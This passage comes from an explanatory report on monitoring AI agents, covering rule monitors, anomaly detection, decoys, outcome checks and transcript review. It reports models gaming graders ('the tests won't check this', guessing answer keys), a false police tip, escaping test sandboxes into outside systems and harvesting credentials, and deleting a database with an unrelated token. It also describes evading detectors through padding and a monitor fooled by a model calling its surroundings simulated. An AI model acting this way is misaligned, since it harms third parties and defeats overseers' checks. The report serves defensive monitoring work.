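Another response is resampling, in which the system asks the model for alternatives and picks one that obeys the rules. Agent-C does this after a call fails its check. Alamdari and colleagues try to act earlier. Their predictive monitor generates several possible continuations of the run without executing them, and counts how many would break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is too high, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

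- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the model's input, based on what the rewritten formula still requires.
- It takes the next action from a second copy of the model whose only instruction is to obey the rules.

The researchers tested this on simulated package deliveries, a cooking game and science experiments, all in text. At least one of these methods reduced violations for every combination of model and setting, and task performance did not fall significantly. No single method was best everywhere. Prediction could help the refund agent, since the agents in Xu and colleagues' tests often repeated a request when the reply was lost. A few samples taken at that moment would probably include a duplicate request.

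Stopping an agent partway through a procedure can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez warn that it may leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the shop's agent cancels an order and a monitor then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the lamp nor the money. For such a procedure, it is safer to check the whole plan before the first irreversible step, or to pass the case to a person with a list of what the agent has already done.

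### Using a language model as the judge

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking a trace against rules. In the simpler one, a language model is given the trace and the rules in plain English and asked whether the agent broke any. In the other, the model only labels each event, as in step 2 above, and a formal monitor checks the sequence of labels against the rules. They tested both on logs from agents working under rules such as "deliver package 1 before package 3".

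The combination was more accurate in all three settings, and small models that only labelled events did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the judges a perfect list of what was true at each step did not reliably improve their accuracy, which suggests that the main difficulty was reasoning about order and time. The comparison slightly favours the monitor because the correct answers came from the formulas, while the judges saw English versions, so any difference in meaning counted as the judge's mistake.

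They then used artificial traces to find out what makes the task hard. In one test, the models had to judge whether event A occurred and event B followed at some later point. The smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and eventually did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy also fell with distance when the rule was more complex. Accuracy dropped similarly when the researchers raised the number of rules from 1 to 20 or described more things at each step.

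Newer models may well do better. The tests also did not let the models use tools, and a model that can write code could program a monitor and run it. But once somebody has written rule 2 as a formula, a program can check it exactly with very little computation, so there is little reason to accept even a small error rate from a model judge. A model is more useful for labelling, such as deciding whether "yes, go on then" counts as a customer's approval.

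### False alarms

A formal monitor applies its rules correctly to the events it receives, but it can still raise many false alarms. In their replay of recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, Kekatos and colleagues used five generic rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: destroying something, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%.

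The problem was the missing approvals described earlier, not the logic. The rules flagged 347 (71.8%) of the 483 attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks made up of steps that look harmless individually, and three separately built monitoring programs flagged exactly the same ones. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because a banking agent's job is to move money. In the travel tasks, they flagged only 11.1% of harmless runs but caught just 16.5% of attacks.

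Most runs are harmless in practice, so a false alarm rate of 29.3% can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day, ten of them bad, and the rules perform as they did overall on AgentDojo. The rules would flag about seven of the bad runs and 2,927 of the harmless ones, so a reviewer would read over 400 reports for each real problem the rules caught. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this general are suitable for triaging runs for human review but not for blocking them automatically.

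Labelling also caused errors. The monitor identified approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", which also appears in "Slack", the name of a messaging service, so it mistook some unrelated tools for approvals. After the researchers corrected this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. When they checked the labels by hand, 47 of 54 tool names were in exactly the right category.

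More specific rules can reduce false alarms. A rule that flagged only emails to people outside the user's contacts cut false alarms on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%, but detection also fell, from 42.5% to 39.2%. The shop's rule 2 is even more specific and would rarely fire on an ordinary refund. However, it would raise a false alarm if a customer's bank returned the first payment and the agent correctly paid again.

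An alarm also has to come early enough to prevent the harm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at the final call, which is early enough only if the monitor can block that call rather than check the logs afterwards. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

Many errors can't be detected from the order of events. On R-Judge, a set of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, the generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved content, such as bad advice or private information in a message. Claude's false police tip was also a content error, since it required only one form and no forbidden sequence of actions.

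A trace check can include some rules about content. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every file path, identifier and number in an agent's answer must appear in something a tool returned. With standard instructions, the largest model they tested answered about half of the questions about software correctly, but never with all of its details backed by tool results. It was apparently answering from memory. A refusal to answer passes this check automatically because it contains no details. The police tip's "someone matching the description" would probably pass too, because it has no path, identifier or number.

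### Several agents and no shared clock

All these monitors read a single sequence of events. But suppose one of the shop's agents confirms returns and another pays refunds, each on its own server with its own log. If the second server's clock is a few seconds slow, a merged log could place a refund before the confirmation that led to it, and the monitor would report a violation of rule 1 that never happened.

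Without a common clock, the order of two events is certain only if one could have influenced the other, for example through a message that one agent sent after the first event and the other received before the second. Rule 1 could then require the confirmation to be an event that could have influenced the refund. Causal Past Logic, proposed in May 2026, is a temporal logic for agents whose events don't form a single sequence.

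Rule 2 is harder to check this way. If two agents refund the same lamp at the same moment, neither agent's history includes the other's refund, so each history looks correct on its own. The violation appears only where both refunds are recorded, which for payments is the payment service.

### How this differs from access control

A monitor that refuses the second refund works much like an access control system, since both receive a request and allow or deny it. For decades, access control has also had rules that depend on past actions. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash described in 1989, a consultant who has read one bank's files loses access to its competitor's. For rule 2, the shop could therefore buy either kind of product and get the same protection.

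An ordinary access rule has the form G(request → allowed), where "allowed" depends only on the request, its sender and the current settings. If the formula also contains O, F or X, the verdict depends on other events, so a gate without memory cannot compute it.

A monitor can also report a violation when there is no request to refuse, such as an overdue refund under rule 4. The shop can use the same formulas to check finished runs. If it adds rule 2 in June, it can check May's traces to find the customers who received two refunds and learn how often its agent made that mistake.

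## Detecting departures from an agent's usual behaviour

Rules catch only foreseen errors, so an operator can also record what an agent usually does and look for runs that differ from this baseline, which are called anomalies. Not every anomaly is an error, so somebody still has to judge each one.

### Building a baseline

The operator chooses features, which are measurable properties of a run: the tools the agent calls, the order, number and timing of those calls, the data it reads, and where it sends messages or money. A program computes the typical values of these features over past runs and scores each new run by its distance from them. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

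Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the score

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where h is a list of d measurements, μ holds their averages over past runs and σ holds their standard deviations (a measure of spread). Their measurements are activations, the numbers inside the model just before it takes a step, and a run's score is that of its most unusual step.

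The formula also works for simpler features. Suppose the refund agent's past runs average 6 tool calls (standard deviation 2) and $60 paid (standard deviation $40). A run with 14 calls and a $180 payment is 4 standard deviations above average on calls and 3 on money, so its score is √(4² + 3²) / √2, or about 3.5. The shop could set the threshold at the score that only 1% of its good past runs exceeded. It would then expect false alarms on about 1% of good runs, as long as the agent and its customers stay the same.

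The choice of features limits which errors the detector can catch. A double refund of the 180-dollar lamp, with one extra call, scores 5.3 because the 360-dollar total is so unusual. The same mistake with a 40-dollar lamp scores 0.5 and passes. Counting payments per order would reveal both, but a shop that thought of this feature could just as easily have written a rule against double refunds.

Detecting changes in the order and content of tool calls requires other measures. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. It also proposes comparing how often the agent uses each tool, and with what parameter values, from one period to the next.

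### From human insiders to AI agents

Security teams developed these methods to watch people and programs that already had valid access. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that anomaly detection is appealing because it could find people abusing legitimate privileges in ways that are hard to define in a policy. An employee may have permission to open every customer record but no reason to open them all in one night. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) applied the idea to software, using short sequences of a program's requests to the operating system to separate normal from abnormal operation. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) puts agents in the same category as insiders because they too can act with legitimate credentials.

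Agents are harder to profile than conventional programs because they can take different paths on the same request, even with the same model and instructions. A baseline has to be wide enough to include this variation, so more errors can fall within it undetected. Single answers also vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeated answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

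An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly if the developer updates the model, and the operator may not know about the update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that appeared in all eight runs of an experiment in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The model's name and version label had not changed, and the researchers concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This is one case, but a baseline fitted in May could have been useless a month later. Naagarajan and Streif likewise found that their baseline stopped working when the agent changed.

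New tools cause a similar problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, hid tool names from a detector that had learned to use those names. When it recognised none of the tools, its false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

Unlike an employee, though, an agent can repeat last month's work on demand. An operator who learns of an update can run both versions on the same stored requests and measure the drift, as *RADE* (2026) suggests:

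D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

If the refund agent's new version reaches a different outcome on 40 of 500 old complaints, D is 8%. The shop would also need to run the old version twice, because if those two runs differ on 30 complaints, ordinary variation could explain most of the difference between versions. A change may be an improvement, so D only identifies the cases to inspect. D also misses changes within an outcome, such as when both versions pay a refund but the new one pays 150 dollars instead of 180.

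Slow drift makes it hard to decide when to refit the baseline. Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually teach a self-learning system that misuse is normal, and the same can happen without an attacker. If the agent wrongly refuses slightly more refunds each week and the shop refits the baseline weekly, no single week looks odd. If the shop never refits it, every new product and holiday season produces false alarms. Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one would reveal the slow change, but would also produce more alarms to check. Current agent frameworks lack the infrastructure to maintain even one baseline across sessions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

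### Anomalies and errors

Whether a run is unusual and whether it is wrong are separate questions, as these four cases from the shop illustrate.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent refunds 60 dollars after the warehouse confirms a return. | Since its first day, the agent has left out the delivery charge, which the shop's policy says to refund. |
| **Unusual** | A manufacturer recalls a lamp, and the agent pays 400 refunds in an afternoon. | The agent follows a command hidden in an email and sends money to an account it has never paid before. |

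The recall would set off a false alarm. A reviewer could clear it quickly, provided the system hadn't already blocked 400 customers' refunds.

The delivery charge is the more serious problem because it wouldn't trigger an alarm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, since these runs are typical of the baseline and the shop would have to flag nearly every run to catch them. If somebody corrected the agent, its first correct refunds would look unusual. A baseline is therefore better at detecting new errors than errors the agent has always made.

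Naagarajan and Streif reduce this problem by fitting their baseline only to runs that succeeded. Their method remained useful even when about 30% of those supposed successes were unnoticed failures. But the operator needs another way to tell which runs succeeded. If nobody at the shop has noticed the missing delivery charges, every faulty refund will go into the "successful" set.

### Rare errors and false alarms

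Because harmless runs far outnumber bad ones, even a detector much more accurate than the generic approval rules raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an operator's agents make 100,000 runs a day and 10 of them are wrong. A detector catches 95% of the wrong runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It will flag 9 or 10 real errors and about 1,000 harmless runs, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

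share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of runs that are wrong, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% moves the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises it to 8.7%.

Neglecting p is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. He assumed a small computer installation with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught both intrusions but also flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Raising that share to 66% would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Axelsson also cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

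The next table shows what an operator with 100,000 runs and 10 errors a day can gain from fewer false alarms or from a second check. The second check is a hypothetical reviewer, perhaps a language model, that confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Real errors among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
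| 0.1% | About 109 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | About 20 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 1%, then a second check | About 59 | 8.6 | 15% |

At five minutes per alarm, reviewing all 1,009 would take people 84 hours a day, while reviewing the 59 left after the second check would take about five. The second check misses about one real error a day that the detector caught. It also needs information the detector didn't use, such as the payment service's ledger, because a reviewer given only the features that triggered the alarm would tend to repeat the detector's mistakes.

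Anomaly detection produces a larger share of false alarms when the agent is more reliable. If 1% of runs were wrong instead of 0.01%, nearly half of the alarms would be real, even without a second check.

### Experiments on agents' traces

Several teams have tested these methods on agents since late 2025. Many report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad run higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common bad runs are, so when they are rare, most alarms can be false even if AUROC is high.

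The highest detection rates come from *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), in which IBM researchers studied silent failures, runs that go wrong without a clear error signal. They collected traces from two systems of cooperating agents, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. They varied the users' requests, the models and the quality of the instructions, and let failures arise from these variations. Each detector received 16 features, such as the number of steps, the time taken and the amount of text processed.

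On the stock market data, a detector that modelled only normal runs caught 96.4% of the anomalies. The published figures imply that it also flagged 9 of 271 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. A detector trained on labelled normal and anomalous runs caught 97.0% and flagged one normal run. On the smaller research and writing data, 87.5% of the first detector's alarms and 93.4% of the second's were correct.

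The detectors would probably perform worse in everyday use. More than 60% of the traces were anomalous, and in 100,000 mostly good runs, a 3.3% false-alarm rate would produce about 3,300 false alarms. The labels also don't clearly separate unusual runs from wrong ones. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, so an assistant that looked up two companies in turn could count as a failure. The counts of tools and steps were among the most informative features, partly because of that definition. Both detectors missed the same 13 anomalies, mostly short runs in which the agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error.

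*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It gave teams of agents escape-room puzzles built from small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong. Five models produced 5,200 traces, and all the errors arose naturally. The researchers tested 25 detection methods on a subset in which about 20% of actions were wrong.

- With no labels, the only useful methods were language models reading the traces, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.60.
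- With normal examples only, the best method reached 0.70.
- With a few labelled errors, the best methods reached 0.80, and with full labels 0.88.

An operator with a new agent usually has few or no labelled errors, so the lower figures are more relevant. Mistakes in choosing which puzzle to attempt next were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51 across the methods. The agents differed in where they went wrong, and a stronger model did not make fewer errors of every type. Depending on the model, 7.7% to 30.4% of failed actions occurred in puzzles the agent went on to solve.

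Naagarajan and Streif tested their baseline on 660 simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a retailer. Only 64 succeeded. Most failures were omissions, where the agent stopped early and often handed the customer to a person. Distance in the model's activations gave an AUROC of 0.787. Counting steps gave 0.716, so much of the signal was available without looking inside the model. Length was unreliable, however, because failing airline runs were longer than successful ones and failing retail runs were slightly shorter. A language model did no better than chance when asked whether each run had succeeded.

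At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of the alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be real if 1% of runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, not replace their review. The monitor also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most agents built on closed models.

Other experiments use deliberate attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data. In their own tests, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% it would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one. An attacker could also evade it by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text, which cut detection from 77.1% to 3.3%.

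In one study, none of the detectors trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. Some had apparently learned how the first benchmark's examples were written. The token "2026", for instance, appeared in most of the harmless training traces and few of the attacked ones. Detectors trained on the second benchmark did well there, so the others failed because what they had learned didn't transfer.

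| Study | Where the errors came from | Share of bad cases in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock market data | Arose naturally, some under deliberately poor instructions | 62% of runs | 96.4% detected, 3.3% false alarms (normal examples only) |
| Ma and colleagues | Arose naturally | About 20% of actions | AUROC 0.70 (normal examples only) |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Arose naturally | 90% of runs | AUROC 0.787; about 63% detected at 10% false alarms |
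| Abbasi and colleagues | Injected attacks | 50% of runs | 77.1% detected, 19.2% false alarms |

Injected errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but they may be easier to spot than real ones. *AgentForesight* (2026) built most of its failed mathematics and coding runs by altering successful ones. Training on synthetic data doesn't guarantee an accurate detector. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. All four studies in the table used benchmarks or purpose-built systems, so none measures how a detector performs on a company's own agents over months of ordinary work.

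### Comparing intentions with actions

A narrower signal is a mismatch between what an agent did and what it was supposed to do or said it was doing. Checking for one doesn't require a history of past runs, so it can work on an agent's first day.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects both sides of this comparison from outside the agent's code. It reads the messages between the agent and its model, and uses the operating system's kernel to record actions such as opening files and starting programs. To link a message to an action, it checks which program started which, whether the action followed the message within a fraction of a second, and whether the same file name or address appears in both. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for inconsistencies.

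In one test of AgentSight, a coding agent was told to download and build a program. The program's instructions led it to a webpage with a hidden command, which made the agent send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%. The evidence for its accuracy is a handful of case studies, with no detection or false-alarm rates.

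Abbasi and colleagues tested a related monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck. It uses a language model to check the user's request and the agent's actions so far for signs that the newest step serves a goal the user never set. AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on a benchmark where the trained detectors had failed to transfer. With an open model, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 10 alarms would be correct if 2% of runs were hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the false alarm rate fell to 3.8% on that benchmark but reached 31.3% on another.

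A mismatch is most likely when an attacker has redirected the agent, while an honest mistake may produce no mismatch. When the shop's agent repeats the lamp refund, the customer has asked for a refund, and the agent intends to give one, says so in its messages to the model's operator, and does it. The action fits both the request and the stated intention, but the agent had a fact wrong.

### Decoy files and credentials

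An operator can also plant something that no legitimate task should touch, such as a false password file or an access token that opens nothing, and raise an alarm when anyone uses it. Security engineers call these decoys honeytokens or canaries. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues proposed using them against human insiders in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) studied them as an alternative to profiling users' behaviour, which had high false-alarm rates.

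For the shop, a decoy could be an order that no customer placed. An agent that refunds it has gone wrong, whether through an attack, a faulty tool or its own error. Tracebit, which sells decoys, points out in *How do I verify an AI agent hasn't been hijacked* that the alarm does not depend on knowing why the agent left its task, or on the agent's own account of what it did.

Decoys raise few false alarms because an agent working correctly has almost no reason to use them. If decoys caught only 2 of the 10 daily errors in the earlier example, and one harmless run in 100,000 touched a decoy, two of the three alarms would be real. That is a far higher share than with the detector that caught 95% of errors.

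Decoys still cause false alarms. A coding agent that searches every file in a folder will open any decoy there, and Tracebit acknowledges that approved agents eventually trip decoys. Its product steers approved agents away from them, which reduces false alarms but makes the decoys a weaker test of those agents.

The chance of catching an agent that is looking for credentials depends on how many decoys it could pick. If it chooses at random among m real credentials and k decoys, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the probability of detection as

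k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β allows for alarms that fail. With one real token, four decoys and alarms that always work, the chance is 80%. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database went looking for a token and used one from an unrelated file, so decoys might have caught it. But an agent that can tell which token works has no need to choose at random, and the probability can then collapse. *PHANTOM* (2026) notes that standard decoys are often easy to recognise, because they have generic usernames and settings where real credentials reflect the organisation that made them.

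Even a perfect decoy reveals only errors that involve the decoy. The double refund used a real order and the real payment service. Yue's agent deleted real emails, and the false police tip went through a real form. An agent is likely to make most of its mistakes in the systems where it does its job, and the operator can't fill those with decoys without disrupting its work.

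## Checking results and reviewing transcripts

Most of an agent's mistakes show up in the systems where it works, as a wrong payment, a deleted file or a changed record. An operator can therefore check those systems for errors, even if the run broke no rule and looked ordinary. The operator can also read the stored transcripts to see how the agent produced the result.

### Comparing the state before and after

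An outcome check needs a program that doesn't rely on the agent. For refunds, it could work like this:

1. Before the run, the checker saves the relevant records, such as the order and the payment service's ledger.
2. It works out from the request and the shop's rules which changes should follow.
3. After the run, it saves the same records again and lists what changed.
4. It compares the expected changes with the actual ones.

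Comparing the list of expected changes with the list of actual changes shows which work was left undone and which changes nobody asked for. For the lamp, the expected list contains one refund of 180 dollars and the actual list contains two, so there is one refund too many. A simpler check for whether the customer had received 180 dollars would pass this run despite the extra refund.

D is harder to interpret when other people or programs change the same records during the run. In their database tests, Zheng and colleagues used a checker that read the final state and a log of every write, including who made it. They wrote its requirements separately from the guards they were testing, so that a mistake in a guard would not automatically recur in the checker. The checker counted a task as safely completed if the final state was right, even when another program had produced it. That is reasonable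 for judging whether the database is correct, but it can credit an agent with someone else's work, such as when a member of staff refunds the lamp by hand while the agent does nothing.

The comparison also covers only the records the checker saves. It would miss the agent's false claim to the courier because the courier's system belongs to another company.

### The agent's own report

At the end of the lamp run, the agent might report that it had refunded 180 dollars. The report would be honest, but shaped by the same mistaken belief that caused the second payment.

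An agent's confidence may be no more informative. Zheng and colleagues had small and medium-sized models state their confidence in each database change they proposed. The models put 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence scale. Without a guard, 41.7% of decisions by the models that never declined to act would have been unsafe. Confidence separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as a coin toss, and two larger models did no better. The models could not have known which proposals were unsafe, because the data had changed after they read it.

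Questioning the agent helps only a little. Anthropic replayed the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would supposedly not read. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. An investigator could get quite different accounts of the same action by rewording the question.

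### Right results reached the wrong way

Unlike a report, an outcome check shows what happened, but an agent can pass it by doing something it should not have done to reach the right result. Shah and Kathrotia cite APEX-Harm, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which agents often produced correct work but also took an unauthorised action.

Agents may even take the limits of a check into account. Anthropic used a model to search its training records for episodes in which Claude recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The model flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the reasoning was some version of "the tests won't check this". In one of them, Mythos 5 noted that force-quitting and restarting a program technically broke its instructions, but that only the final file would be graded. In another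 15.5%, Mythos 5 tried to guess the answer key. For example, it worked out that an answer was 7 and then gave 6, because it thought 6 was probably the answer in the key. If it was, an outcome check would have marked the wrong answer correct.

An operator can count such cases separately by checking the trace against rules as well as checking the outcome. Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 complaints and 90 end with the right refund. In 12 of those 90, the agent paid before the warehouse confirmed the return, and the parcel happened to arrive later. The agent's success rate is 90% by outcome alone and 78% if it also has to follow the procedure. The lower figure is a better guide to next month's results, because some parcels may not arrive after the agent has paid.

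The shop should count a departure from procedure only when the step protects something. If its manual lists the order record before the courier's record, for example, an agent that reads them in the reverse order has done no harm.

An agent can also complete some tasks only by breaking a rule. Anthropic now trains its models on some deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. An operator's tests need some of these tasks too, because a test that rewards only completion counts an honest "I could not do this" as a failure.

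### Tools that return wrong data

Benchmarks such as ToolMaze, which Zheng and colleagues mention among related work, inject failures into an agent's tasks. An error message is fairly easy to handle, but wrong data that looks plausible is harder. Suppose the order service returns the price of a different lamp, and the agent refunds 180 dollars for one that cost 108. The trace is consistent because the agent refunded the price the tool returned. A monitor reading the same reply would approve the refund, and so would an outcome check that got the price from the order service.

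The checker therefore needs a source that is independent of the agent's. Here that could be the payment service's record of what the customer originally paid. Comparing two services would not be enough if both copy their prices from the same faulty table.

### Information that goes out of date

Data that was correct when the agent read it can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. The usual protection is to check the data again in the same step as the action. This check is useful only if it can distinguish changes in the data that matter from those that don't.

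In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent reads version 17 of a record, which says that a data snapshot has passed validation and is ready for use. Before the agent acts, someone updates an unrelated audit field, and the record moves to version 18. The agent's action is still safe. If the validation had failed in the meantime, the record would also have moved to version 18, but the action would be unsafe. A check of the version number treats both cases the same way.

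In September 2026, the researchers compared this version check with the two guards described earlier, one that blocks a write after any change and one that checks specific safety conditions.

| What the check compares | Harmless changes that led to a block | Tasks safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the database has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
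| Whether the declared safety conditions still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered, so the two stricter ones were no safer on these cases. They also saved little time. The median write took 0.19 milliseconds with the condition check and 0.10 milliseconds with the version check.

For a refund, the conditions would be that the warehouse has confirmed the return, nobody has refunded the order and the amount is no more than the customer paid. If the customer changes their phone number while the agent is working, the refund still goes through. The version check would block the refund, but it needs no list of conditions, so it may be a reasonable stopgap where nobody has written one. A condition check is also harder to build if the facts are in several places. The payment service can check its own ledger as it pays, but it cannot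 freeze the warehouse's records at the same moment.

The version check failed when it relied on the agent. In one variant, it compared the current version with the number the model had written in its request, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, and the unsafe write went through. When the software used its own note of the version it had shown the model, there were no unsafe writes under the declared conditions.

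### Steps in a large transcript review

Outcome checks cover only the records that someone thought to compare. A transcript can reveal other problems, such as a false statement in a form, but most operators have far more transcripts than people can read. Reviewers usually narrow a large set down in stages.

Transcript review begins with a question and a set of runs suitable for answering it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions to find out how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Simulated tests would have been a poor substitute because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

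A quick search then removes runs that are very unlikely to matter, for example by looking for web addresses or for two payments on the same order. A language model reads the remaining runs and flags suspicious ones for people to read. Each stage can discard a bad run, and later stages will not recover it.

For that reason, the reviewers also need to estimate how many errors they missed. Suppose the shop screens 50,000 transcripts, flags 600 and finds 40 real errors among them. Staff then read 500 of the other 49,400, chosen at random, and find one more error. That rate suggests about 99 missed errors, more than twice as many as the review found. The estimate is very rough, because one error in 500 is compatible with anything from about 3 missed errors to about 550. Even if the staff had found none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 500. In general, when reviewers find no errors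 in n randomly chosen transcripts, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence.

Random samples help little with very rare events. Reviewers can also include bad runs that they already know about or have made up, and count how many the screen catches. This measures only how well the screen catches similar errors.

### The accuracy of model reviewers

Model reviewers appear to have difficulty locating the mistake in a long record. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs by teams of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. They also report that models able to read very long texts did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of traces annotated by people. A reviewer can flag a bad run without finding the right step, so these results do not measure how well models screen runs.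 But they are a reason for people to read the run itself and not just the model's explanation. Earlier tests of language models as judges also found that they had trouble with the order of events over long traces.

Anthropic's incidents offer a more direct test of screening, because people had already established what went wrong. The company ran its offline monitor, a Claude Opus 4.8 reviewer followed by a second filter, on transcripts from three of the incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack on the real company. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed that incident. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and replies, the monitor flagged about 50% of its actions.

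The third incident suggests that reviewers should still sometimes see an agent's reasoning. An internal research model broke into an outside company's system and later realised that the target was real. The monitor flagged the incident, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. Reviewing each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, would have caught all three incidents.

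Context also affects how a model interprets evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the same model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. A reviewer may therefore do better if it judges some of the evidence in isolation before reading the agent's account.

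Anthropic's researchers read flagged outputs from their model graders but could not check all of them by hand. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. Likewise, if the shop's reviewer flags 2% of runs in May and 4% in June, the rise deserves attention even if neither figure is accurate, provided the reviewer has not changed.

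### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

The largest published review of this kind began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. Anthropic searched the transcripts of cybersecurity tests it had been running since February 2025 for signs that Claude had also reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations.

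The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. It notified the test partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so without the review the incidents might never have been found.

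But the 141,006 runs did not include every relevant one. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the transcripts, and it missed a batch from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. When it scanned the missing batch, it found a fourth incident, from January.

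SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from ending the run. It then reached the internet and got into an outside system, where it used a stored password to gain administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed account settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

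Anthropic also reports that the model tried to abort seven more times. Nobody was watching for this, although software can easily detect repeated requests to stop. In this case, an alert based on the agent's messages would have been useful.

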